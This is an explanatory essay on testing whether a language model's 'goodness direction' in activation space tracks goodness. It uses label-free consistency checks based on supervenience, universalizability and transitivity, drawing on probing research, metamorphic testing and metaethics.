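# Supervenience, universalizability and transitivity as tests of a model's goodness direction

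## What a goodness direction is and why it is hard to validate

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Some properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of these activations. For example, a weighted sum of the numbers in one list is enough to tell whether a film review is favourable. A *goodness direction* is a vector in this space along which situations appear to be ordered from morally worse to morally better.

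*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan et al., 2021) identified the first "moral direction" in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and used it to steer a second model away from toxic text. Anyone who relies on such a direction needs to know that it tracks goodness rather than legality, a pleasant tone, or whatever most people approve of. Comparing its scores with human moral verdicts is not enough to establish this, because people disagree about the verdicts and have sometimes agreed on the wrong ones.

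One proposal is to do without verdicts and test only for features that any moral predicate should have, whatever turns out to be good. Three candidates come from moral philosophy. *Supervenience* is the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. *Universalizability* is the principle that a moral verdict on one case holds for every case with the same qualitative features, meaning those that can be stated without naming any particular individual, place or time. *Transitivity* means that if A is better than B, which is itself better than C, A must also be better than C.

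### Activations, directions and scores

A model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector of numbers per token, called the *activation vector*. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, each vector has 2,048 entries. To get a single vector h(x) for a whole scenario x, a researcher picks a layer, then either picks one token's vector or averages the vectors across tokens. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token's vector, while *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages over all tokens.

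A direction w is another vector of the same length. The *score* of a scenario is the dot product of the two:

s(x) = w·h(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x)

Researchers usually scale w to length 1, and the score is then the distance that h(x) extends along w.

This invented example shows the arithmetic with three entries instead of 2,048. Let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and consider four scenarios about a lost wallet.

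| | Scenario x | h(x) | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana finds Ben's wallet and returns it with the money inside | (3, 2, 1) | 3.4 |
| B | Ana finds Ben's wallet and leaves it where it lies | (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 |
| C | Ana finds Ben's wallet and keeps the money | (−2, −1, 1) | −2.0 |
| D | Ben finds Ana's wallet and keeps the money | (−1, −2, 3) | −2.2 |

For A, the sum is 0.6×3 + 0.8×2 + 0×1 = 3.4. The third entry doesn't affect any score because its weight is zero. C and D describe the same conduct with the two people swapped, and their scores differ by 0.2. That gap is small compared with the 5.4 between A and C, but anyone testing this direction for universalizability will have to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

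A *pointwise score* is a number assigned to one scenario on its own. A *pairwise choice* is the model's answer when it is given two scenarios together and asked which is better. Scores can always be turned into choices by picking the higher number, and those choices are always transitive, because if 3.4 exceeds 0.6 and 0.6 exceeds −2.0, then 3.4 exceeds −2.0. When the model chooses between pairs directly, it might pick A over B, B over C and then C over A. This is a *cycle*, and no ranking of the three scenarios can reproduce it. Pointwise scores therefore can't test transitivity. The test needs pairwise choices, or a score read from the activations that a whole pair produces.

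### How researchers find a direction

The usual method is to train a *probe*, a simple, usually linear function that predicts a property from the activations. The researcher labels a set of examples, say 1 for acceptable and 0 for wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the probe's weights until the weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups. Those weights are the direction. Reblitz-Richardson fitted each probe's 2,048 weights and a constant using 32 pairs of sentences.

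Yu and colleagues use a simpler method, subtracting the average vector of the wrong examples from the average vector of the acceptable ones. If A and B are acceptable and C and D are wrong, the averages are (2, 1, 1.5) for the acceptable examples and (−1.5, −1.5, 2) for the wrong ones. The difference is (3.5, 2.5, −0.5), or about (0.81, 0.58, −0.12) when scaled to length 1. This is close to w but not equal to it, so two reasonable methods can give slightly different "goodness directions" from the same model and examples.

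Schramowski and colleagues needed less labelling. They picked actions that earlier work had marked as positive, neutral or negative, and turned them into questions such as "Should I lie?" As the direction, they used the axis along which the model's vectors for these questions varied most. This axis accounted for about 26% of the variation.

Researchers can also search for a direction without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions add up to one and are not both near one half. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. The two conditions are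 consistency rules, which relate the outputs for related inputs to each other but don't specify which output is correct or which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the orientation that gave the higher accuracy.

By 2026 there was considerable evidence that language models contain linearly readable moral structure. Yu and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a separating direction for all five in each of the seven base models they examined, though the separation was slight in some. The results in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging. Linear probes trained on 23 models to predict graded human judgments explained only 34% of the variance in the moral dimension they recovered best.

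Much of this structure concerns the topic of a text rather than goodness. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones. Yu and colleagues contrast scenarios about one moral concern with scenarios about the others or about social convention. A direction for the topic of care could give high scores both to comforting a child and to hitting one. Li and colleagues averaged the activations for typical caring actions and for typical harmful actions, and the two averages pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 of the 23 models. The averages for sanctity and degradation diverged in every model. Whether a model separates better from worse along a line therefore seems to depend on the moral subject. Even a direction that does separate them may be responding to cue words or to evaluation in general, as *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*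 (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) found for many components that look moral.

### Why moral labels are a weak yardstick

Suppose a researcher has a direction that does run from worse to better. The standard way to validate it is to have people label new scenarios and count how often the scores agree with the labels.

People can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave each of 500 short, clear items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, to three annotators. The annotators agreed on 88.1% of the final labels but much less on the reasons. When they judged an everyday case wrong, they could select from ten moral principles, such as harm, justice and gratitude, and the overlap between two annotators' selections averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini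 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority label on 88 to 89% of items, roughly the rate at which the people matched each other. At that level of agreement, we can learn little more about a model from the labels, because a remaining mismatch may be the model's mistake or the majority's. Machidon and colleagues use the majority label as a practical point of comparison and don't claim that it is moral truth.

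Agreement drops with messier material. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets in which 23 trained annotators had marked the moral concerns expressed, and found low to moderate agreement. When a classifier learned the habits of each annotator, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for rare categories) at predicting individual labels rose from 62.6 to 72.8. This suggests that a fair part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, which a majority vote erases, rather than from carelessness or the brevity of tweets. The annotators disagreed even though they were only asked which concerns a tweet expressed, not who was right.

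Even where people agree on moral questions, history shows that their consensus is unreliable. In slaveholding societies, respectable opinion long held that hiding an escaped slave was a kind of theft. To see how this affects validation, suppose that in the wallet example a second direction u = (1, 0, 0) represents social approval in such a society. It gives A, B, C and D the scores 3, 1, −2 and −1. Like w, it puts A and B above zero and C and D below, so the labels "acceptable, acceptable, wrong, wrong" fit both directions perfectly. Now add a scenario E, in which Ana hides an escaped slave from the slave catchers, with h(E) = (−1, 3, 0). The two directions disagree about E, because w gives it 1.8 and u gives it −1. An annotator from that society would label E "wrong", which would count in favour of u. A present-day annotator would label E correctly, but nobody can list which of today's confident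 labels are wrong in the same way.

Probes for truth have the same problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe fitted only on cases where the truth and the prescribed answer coincide cannot distinguish the two, even when the truth is still readable in the activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of truth probes on negated statements. The probes failed, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that they had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. The paper itself takes the milder view that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with the target, and that some of these correlations reflect a real representation of the target.

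Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes "true" from "believed" because they know which past beliefs were false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that separates falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. This probe lies at nearly a right angle to the probe for truth, so "true" and "believed at the time" are distinct directions in the model. To separate "good" from "called good" in the same way, an experimenter would need a set of actions that people call good but that are not, and could not use people's verdicts to identify them.

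There is some reason to expect a model to represent what people call good, whether or not it represents goodness, because it is trained to predict what people write, and people write a lot of praise and blame. Burns and colleagues raise the same general problem for truth. A model that imitates human text may reproduce human errors, and a model trained to give answers that people rate highly may learn errors that the raters cannot detect. Schramowski and colleagues say that their moral direction reflects the social norms in the training text, which for the model they studied are mostly those of English-speaking cultures of this century, and they deny that it shows what is actually right. A moral relativist might answer that there is nothing further to look for, since being good just is having the approval of some group. Anyone who rejects relativism needs a way to tell a direction that represents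 goodness from one that represents what people call good, and more labels of the same sort will not provide it.

### Formal features and what they can rule out

"Keeping Ben's money is wrong" and "hiding the fugitive is right" are substantive moral claims. Formal features concern only how verdicts relate to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If the sum, the method, the customers' trust, the use of the money and every consequence stay the same, it seems that a second embezzlement could not be right. One can accept this without a view on why, or even whether, embezzlement is wrong. The slaveholder and the abolitionist give opposite verdicts on E, but each makes a mistake if rewording the report changes their verdict.

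This makes *label-free checks* possible. These tests use relations between a model's answers or scores and need no list of correct moral verdicts. In the wallet example, a tester could run three such checks without deciding whether keeping the money is wrong. The tester could reword C without changing the facts ("Ana came across the wallet Ben had lost, and the money in it stayed with her") and see whether the score stays at −2.0. The tester could also compare C with D, provided that nothing else in the story distinguishes Ana from Ben. Finally, the tester could ask the model to choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C, and look for a cycle.

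If goodness really has these features, then a direction must have them to represent goodness accurately, and one that clearly lacks any of them is at best a faulty measure of goodness. That assumption is disputed, since philosophers have challenged all three principles. Even if the features are necessary, they are not sufficient. An accurate legality score would also stay the same under rewording, and under many laws it would not depend on whether Ana or Ben is the finder. If every sign in w were reversed, A would score −3.4 and C would score 2.0, but the reversed direction would still treat like cases alike exactly as well as w does, and its ranking would still be transitive because "worse than" is as transitive as "better than".

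This problem arose early in label-free searches for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the two conditions of Burns and colleagues perfectly. A probe can give the "Yes" version probability 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it lacks it, and give the "No" version the opposite. The two probabilities then always add up to one, and neither is near one half. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which ones a search finds in practice. They added to each film review a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion from a character called Alice. The resulting probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

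## Consistency rules as tests without an answer key

Suppose that in 2023 a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win the cup without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast was wrong, and anyone could have seen this years before the tournament. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this kind of inference into a general method for finding mistakes in models that outperform people. People cannot mark such a model's answers one by one. Moral verdicts pose a related problem, because people can mark them but disagree about the marks.

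### The rule and its moral versions

A *consistency rule* links a relation P among inputs to a relation Q among the correct answers. If x₁, …, xₙ are the inputs and y₁, …, yₙ are their true answers, the rule is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The tester doesn't know the true answers, but can substitute the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). If P holds among the inputs and Q fails among the model's answers, the model is wrong about at least one input, but the check doesn't show which. In the World Cup example, 50% may be too high, 40% may be too low, or both may be wrong.

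When Q requires two answers to be equal, the tester also learns something about the size of the error. Suppose two inputs have the same true value y and the model's answers differ by d. Then

|f(x₁) − y| + |f(x₂) − y| ≥ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| = d

and at least one answer is off by d/2 or more.

The three moral features can all be written this way.

| Feature | P, among the inputs | Q, among the true answers |
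|---|---|---|
| Supervenience | x₁ and x₂ describe cases alike in every descriptive respect | y₁ = y₂ |
| Universalizability | x₂ is x₁ with the individuals exchanged and all qualitative properties kept | y₁ = y₂ |
| Transitivity | x₁, x₂ and x₃ ask whether A is better than B, B better than C, and A better than C | if y₁ and y₂ are both "yes", y₃ is "yes" |

The 0.2 gap between the scores for Ana and Ben, who both kept a wallet, breaks the universalizability rule unless the tester allows a margin. A cycle of three choices breaks the transitivity rule, and any of the three may be the mistake.

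### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have used such rules since the 1990s. To test a program, they normally need an *oracle*, a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on an altered input and comparing the two outputs. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from x to y must be as long as the shortest route from y to x. A program that returns two different lengths has a bug.

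Another of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of equations. Given three equations, it returned the correct solution, (0, 0, ⅓), so checking that answer would not have exposed the fault. But when Chen and colleagues swapped the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that once an engineer has written down a relation, it can be used in millions of automatically generated tests without any human labels. Fluri and colleagues describe their framework as a form of metamorphic testing. They add a focus on questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, whereas earlier work mostly dealt with answers that were merely expensive to obtain.

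### Chess, forecasting and law

Fluri and colleagues tried the framework in three domains. The models they tested are now old, so the results are useful mainly as evidence about the method.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. Leela rates each position from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. The rating should also stay the same after a player makes their only legal move, because a forced move cannot change the expected result. Yet in 6.3% of 400,000 positions from master games, it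 changed by more than 0.05.

Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of more computation on a third check, in which the rating should barely change after Leela plays the move it recommends. Increasing the search from its usual 400 nodes (possible continuations) per position to 3,200, eight times as many, reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a discrepancy counted as a failure.

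They also replaced random sampling of pawnless positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, recombines and alters the positions with the largest discrepancies. Each method tested about 50,000 positions. This adversarial search found discrepancies above 0.75 in 0.09% of its positions (about 45), compared with 0.01% (about 5) for random search. But only 8.9% of its positions had discrepancies above 0.05, compared with 15.0% for random search. Adversarial search is therefore better for finding severe failures, but poor for estimating how common failures are.

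For forecasting, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | What should hold | Question sets | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings of a question get the same probability | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
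| Monotonicity | Forecasts of, say, the 100-metre record never get slower from 2025 to 2040 | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on everything except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues think this suggests that more complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. But part of the contrast comes from the scoring. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities in a negation pair must sum to more than 0.2 above or below 1.

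Randomness explains only some of the violations. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, they found strong violations in about 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when the wording varied.

They then tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by instructing it to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 19 of the 175 pairs to 5, but paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104, and Bayes violations from 30 to 35 of 51. These shifts are small, but there is no sign that improving a model on one check improves it on the others. This is a reason to run all three moral checks on a goodness direction rather than infer one result from another.

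The legal experiments are closest to ethics. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 defendants from a database of criminal records and gave each one ten fictional counterparts, five with a worse record and five with a better one. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each person should get bail. In 78 of the 1,560 cases (5%), the model gave the worse of two records the more lenient answer. Most of these inconsistencies involved the answer "undecided", and only ten were reversals between yes and no. When they raised the setting that controls randomness in the model's answers, the number of inconsistent cases fell to 21.

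Another model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, and then only when the original prediction was close to 50%. But when Fluri and colleagues looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most and reworded that one, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. Only 7% flipped in the other direction. Testing only random rewordings would have made the model look far more stable than it was.

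### Soundness and completeness

A check is *sound* if every violation it finds reflects a real error, and *complete* if every error produces a violation. Fluri and colleagues aimed for soundness and accepted that they would miss some errors.

The test is sound only if P holds among the inputs. In chess this is certain, because a rotated board is exactly equivalent to the original under the rules. It isn't guaranteed in language. Fluri and colleagues had language models write many of the paraphrases and checked them by hand, but they concede that some may still describe a slightly different event.

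Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this kind of problem occurs. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, covering tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis, and found violations in 18% of the tests. When they inspected more than 900 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad alteration of the input. For example, an automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which no longer has the same answer.

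Moral scenarios are at least as easy to change by accident when paraphrasing. "Ana kept the money" and "Ana held on to the money" seem equivalent, but the second could mean that she was looking after it for Ben. Adversarial search makes this problem worse, because a search for paraphrases with very different scores will find both the model's errors and paraphrases that changed the facts, which should score differently. Someone therefore has to check the pairs it returns.

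Cho and colleagues also had labels for the original inputs, so they could see which errors the checks missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong by the label but its answers satisfied the relation. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The checks caught little more than a quarter of the wrong answers, and in about a third of the tests that passed, the original answer was wrong. These figures probably overstate the errors, since some tasks allowed several correct answers, but the pattern makes sense because a model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way. Whether more consistent models tend to be more accurate is a separate empirical question.

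A model can pass consistency tests without being accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and Bayes rules perfectly, but its answers give no information about the future. Similarly, a direction that gives every scenario the same score never violates supervenience or universalizability. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks is not a reason to trust even better models absolutely. Some failures are also rare, so a tester who finds no violations may not have searched hard enough.

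*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety (2025)* argues that when the truth is unknown, a tester can establish only logical consistency. That seems right for a tester who has only the answers, which is why the choice of Q matters so much. In chess and probability, Q follows from the rules of the game or from mathematics. In the bail experiment, it came from the judgement that a worse record should never help a defendant, which is a claim about fairness, though one that hardly anyone would dispute.

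### Does ethics have true answers?

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even when nobody knows it. To apply their unmodified framework to goodness, a tester has to assume that true moral verdicts exist and obey Q.

A moral realist accepts the first assumption and holds that "keeping the money is wrong" states a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If the moral facts also obey the three rules, then a violation means, as in chess, that at least one of the model's verdicts is false.

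LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object to basing moral benchmarks on realism. Comparing a model with an answer key presupposes that moral facts exist and that we have access to them, and they argue that researchers cannot take these contested claims for granted. Consistency rules avoid the second presupposition because we can apply them without knowing what the moral facts are. They still assume that moral facts with a certain structure exist, and the alternatives to realism affect this assumption in different ways.

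An expressivist holds that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, philosophers in this tradition deny that moral statements have substantial truth conditions. On that view, there is no correct answer y to check the model's answer against, so "wrong at least once" loses its ordinary sense. An expressivist can still criticise someone who condemns an act and approves of its exact duplicate, because those attitudes conflict. Expressivists have often used supervenience to support their own view. According to *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, the philosopher R. M. Hare used it to argue against realism and for his view that moral judgements are a kind of prescription, and Simon Blackburn later argued that it supports expressivism.

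Philosophers dispute whether expressivists can explain why the rule binds everyone. Expressivists have traditionally answered that the rule is part of the meaning of moral words. *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism* argues against this answer. *Expressivism, Constructivism, and the Supervenience of Moral Properties (2012)* considers a different explanation, that we disapprove of people who judge identical cases differently, and objects that this is merely an attitude people happen to have. The dispute affects how to interpret a failed check. If the rule is part of the meaning of "wrong", a direction that clearly breaks it doesn't represent moral evaluation. But if the rule only reflects a common dislike of inconsistency, the direction might represent the moral attitudes of someone who lacks that dislike.

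An error theorist agrees with the realist that moral statements are attempts to describe facts, but holds that there are no such facts, so claims like "stealing is wrong" are all false. The rules then hold trivially, because if no act is better than another, duplicates never differ in value and "better than" never forms a cycle. A model that breaks a rule is mistaken, but so is every model that calls anything good. The checks are still useful for the more modest question of whether the model has the *concept* of goodness. There are no unicorns, yet a direction that responded to cows would be a bad representation of "unicorn". Similarly, an error theorist could reject a direction because it doesn't behave as goodness would if goodness existed.

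The rules are least secure on views that accept moral facts but make them depend on minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* also counts as anti-realist. Suppose "better" means "preferred by most people in a society". Three people can each have a transitive ranking, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, while one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. The true answers then form a cycle, and a direction that represented them accurately would fail the transitivity check. Approval may also depend on how someone describes an act. A defender of this view could appeal to what people would approve of after careful reflection, but would then have to show that reflection removes the cycles.

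These disagreements matter less when a model reacts to something unrelated to the cases. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices in moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements do not hold. A realist, an expressivist and an error theorist can all accept this criticism, since none of them thinks an option's label affects its moral standing.

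### Moral performance and moral competence

Sensitivity to labels is also a problem for anyone who wants to know why a model gives the answers it does. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, May and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, *moral performance* is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while *moral competence* is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has memorised the standard dilemmas and the published commentary on them could perform well without being competent.

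*Discerning What Matters (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025)* provides evidence that high scores on familiar cases can overstate a model's moral competence. According to MINT Lab's summary in *Language Model Moral Competence*, language models generally did better than non-expert people on ethical vignettes from published datasets. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new scenarios without morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several of the models did significantly worse than people. The published vignettes had apparently made the task easier by highlighting the facts that mattered. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about how today's models would perform.

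Haas, May and colleagues propose varying each test question along many dimensions, some morally relevant and some not. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testing the weekday uses a consistency rule of the kind Fluri and colleagues use. If two stories differ only in the day (P), the verdicts should match (Q). We can check this without deciding whether the deception is wrong.

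The surprise party needs a different kind of test, because it should change the verdict. To write that test, someone must first judge that the party is morally relevant and makes the lie more acceptable, which is a substantive moral claim, though a fairly safe one. Label-free checks are therefore better at catching a model that responds to irrelevant details than one that ignores relevant ones. The direction that gives every scenario the same score would pass the weekday test, but its scores would not reflect the difference the party makes.

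## Supervenience: the same facts must get the same verdict

Supervenience is the least disputed of the three formal features. R. M. Hare introduced it in 1952 with an example that *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* quotes. Two pictures hang in a gallery, and one is a replica of the other. Someone could say that they are exactly alike except that one is signed, but nobody could sensibly say that they are exactly alike except that one is good. Listeners would ask what makes that one good, and there must be an answer even if the speaker can't find it.

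A signature is itself a difference in paint, so being signed also depends on other features. But anyone who knows what "signed" means knows which features those are. We can understand the word "good" without knowing which features make a picture good, though we are sure that some do.

Hare's moral example is that if St Francis was a good man, then anyone exactly like him in every other respect, including actions, motives and circumstances, must also be good.

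### Versions of the principle

Philosophers state supervenience in several ways, and some are much stronger than others. Let w and v be *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways that everything could have been. Let D(x, w) stand for all the descriptive facts about x in world w, and M(x, w) for all the moral facts about x there. The principle is then

D(x, w) = D(y, v) ⇒ M(x, w) = M(y, v)

*Weak* supervenience requires this only when w and v are the same world, while *strong* supervenience requires it for any two worlds. For example, right acts might be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that obey Kant's categorical imperative in another world with the same descriptive facts. Weak supervenience allows this because each world is internally consistent, but strong supervenience rules it out.

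Hare defended only the weak version. *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* calls this a mistake, citing an argument by James Dreier. We are sure that no actual person matches St Francis in every descriptive respect without being good. We seem equally sure that St Francis could not have been a worse man with all the descriptive facts unchanged, and that second claim is about other possible worlds.

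Both versions compare individual people or acts, while *global* supervenience compares whole worlds. It holds that two worlds with the same descriptive facts also have the same moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that strong supervenience entails global supervenience but dispute whether global entails strong. The individual versions are plausible only if D includes facts about history and surroundings. For example, whether Ana may take £40 from Ben's wallet could depend on whether Ben owes her £40, which a description of the wallet wouldn't reveal. A tester should therefore make sure that the two texts state the same facts, including the background.

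It is also hard to say what belongs in D, which philosophers call the *base*. The Encyclopedia reviews the main candidates:

| Base | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Natural properties | If supernatural beings are possible, two naturally identical situations might differ morally because of them |
| Non-ethical properties | If goodness just is pleasantness, then pleasantness is an ethical property, and two situations could differ in that alone |
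| All properties | The principle becomes trivial, since a moral difference is itself a difference |
| Whatever descriptive words can express | Our language may lack words for some differences that matter |

Another proposal restricts the base to properties that more than one individual could have, which includes being kind but excludes being identical to Ana. Supervenience then also implies that swapping the individuals leaves the verdict unchanged.

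These versions all concern moral facts, whereas *ascriptive* supervenience concerns judgements. On this version, anyone who believes two cases are alike in every base respect but judges them differently makes a mistake. This is the most useful version for testing a model, because it doesn't presuppose moral facts. But since it depends on what the judge believes, a failed test is ambiguous. A model that gives different verdicts on two descriptions of one event may be judging inconsistently, or it may have misread one description and treated the two as different events. A tester can separate these possibilities by asking factual questions about each text, such as who took the money and whether Ben had agreed. If the factual answers match but the verdicts differ, misreading is less likely.

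### What supervenience leaves open

Supervenience is the claim that there is never a moral difference without a descriptive one. It doesn't explain why, and it doesn't include the further claim that moral facts are nothing over and above descriptive ones, which would be a *reduction*. Frank Jackson argued that reduction follows anyway. If supervenience holds, then for every moral property there is some descriptive property, perhaps a very complicated one, that applies to exactly the same things in every possible world. Jackson held that two properties that always apply to the same things are one property. Critics mostly dispute that last step. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, but it is natural to count these as two properties.

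Supervenience also doesn't provide a rule for getting from facts to verdicts. The principle "everyone ought always to do what I want" is consistent with it. So is a moral code in which the only true "rule" for wrongness is an endless list of complete descriptions of wrong acts. The Encyclopedia calls such rules "gruesome". Margaret Little argues that they are too specific to explain anything, and it is hard to see how anyone could act on one.

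This is why *moral particularists*, who deny that general principles can capture our obligations, can accept supervenience. Suppose it is wrong for Ana to take £40 from Ben's wallet. If Ben had stolen the £40 from her the day before, taking it seems permissible. But if Ben's brother has since repaid her, it seems wrong again. Particularists expect such reversals to continue, with no rule that covers them all. Supervenience allows these reversals because each comes with a new fact.

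Supervenience applies only when the facts are the same, so it doesn't require small factual differences to have small effects. One added sentence can rightly move a scenario from one end of a goodness direction to the other. Penalizing the direction for this would test whether its scores change smoothly, which is a different property that morality may not have.

### Is it a conceptual truth?

Many philosophers think supervenience follows from the concept of goodness, so anyone who understands moral words is committed to it. As Michael Smith describes this view, people who flout the requirement show that they don't know how to use evaluative terms.

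The Encyclopedia gives three reasons for the view. First, when a speaker insists that two acts are exactly alike except that one is wrong, we suspect them of misusing the word "wrong". Second, as the case of the embezzling bank manager suggests, we cannot make sense of a right act that exactly duplicates a wrong one, and what we can make sense of seems to depend on our concepts. Third, we know the principle without investigating the world, which would be mysterious if it were a substantive truth. None of these reasons is decisive. We might suspect a misuse of words only because the principle is so obvious that we can't believe anyone would deny it. Some philosophers also think that we can know substantive truths by reflection, and others reject the idea of conceptual truth.

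A separate argument for supervenience doesn't depend on concepts. Henry Sidgwick observed that we accept some arbitrary facts about the physical world, such as the initial arrangement of matter, but cannot accept similarly unexplained variation in right and wrong, which supervenience rules out.

The doubts about supervenience have different targets, and they would affect a test in different ways.

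Nicholas Sturgeon argues that no version of the supervenience principle is both interesting and acceptable to all sides. He accepts that the moral supervenes on the natural, but only because he already thinks moral properties are natural, and he sees no reason for his opponents to agree. In *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, Ridge replies with a version whose base, the set of properties on which the moral supervenes, includes anything descriptive or non-ethical.

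A tester can avoid this dispute by using two descriptions of the same situation. Since the situation is the same, even the "trivial" version of supervenience, which includes all properties in the base, requires the same verdict for both descriptions. That version is useless in metaphysics but adequate here, because the test changes the text while keeping the situation fixed. The dispute returns if the tester pairs two distinct situations and claims that they match in every respect that could matter.

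**Other worlds.** Anandi Hattiangadi points out that we can conceive of either utilitarianism or a rival theory being true, with all the descriptive facts the same. If what we can conceive is a guide to what is possible, strong supervenience fails. The Encyclopedia replies with an analogy. Someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of its atoms having 100 protons or 110, but shouldn't conclude that some possible plutonium atoms have 100 and others 110. Likewise, we can be unsure which moral theory is true without thinking that the true theory varies from world to world.

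Gideon Rosen also rejects strong supervenience, but keeps a weaker kind of necessity. On his view, basic moral principles could have been different, but we hold them fixed whenever we ask what would follow if some ordinary fact changed. Dreier objects that this makes morality a matter of luck, because in some world otherwise just like ours, a parent's love for a child would be evil.

Neither doubt weakens the test much, because the test needs only weak supervenience or Rosen's version. When a tester invents a story about a wallet, nobody supposes that the basic moral principles change between tellings.

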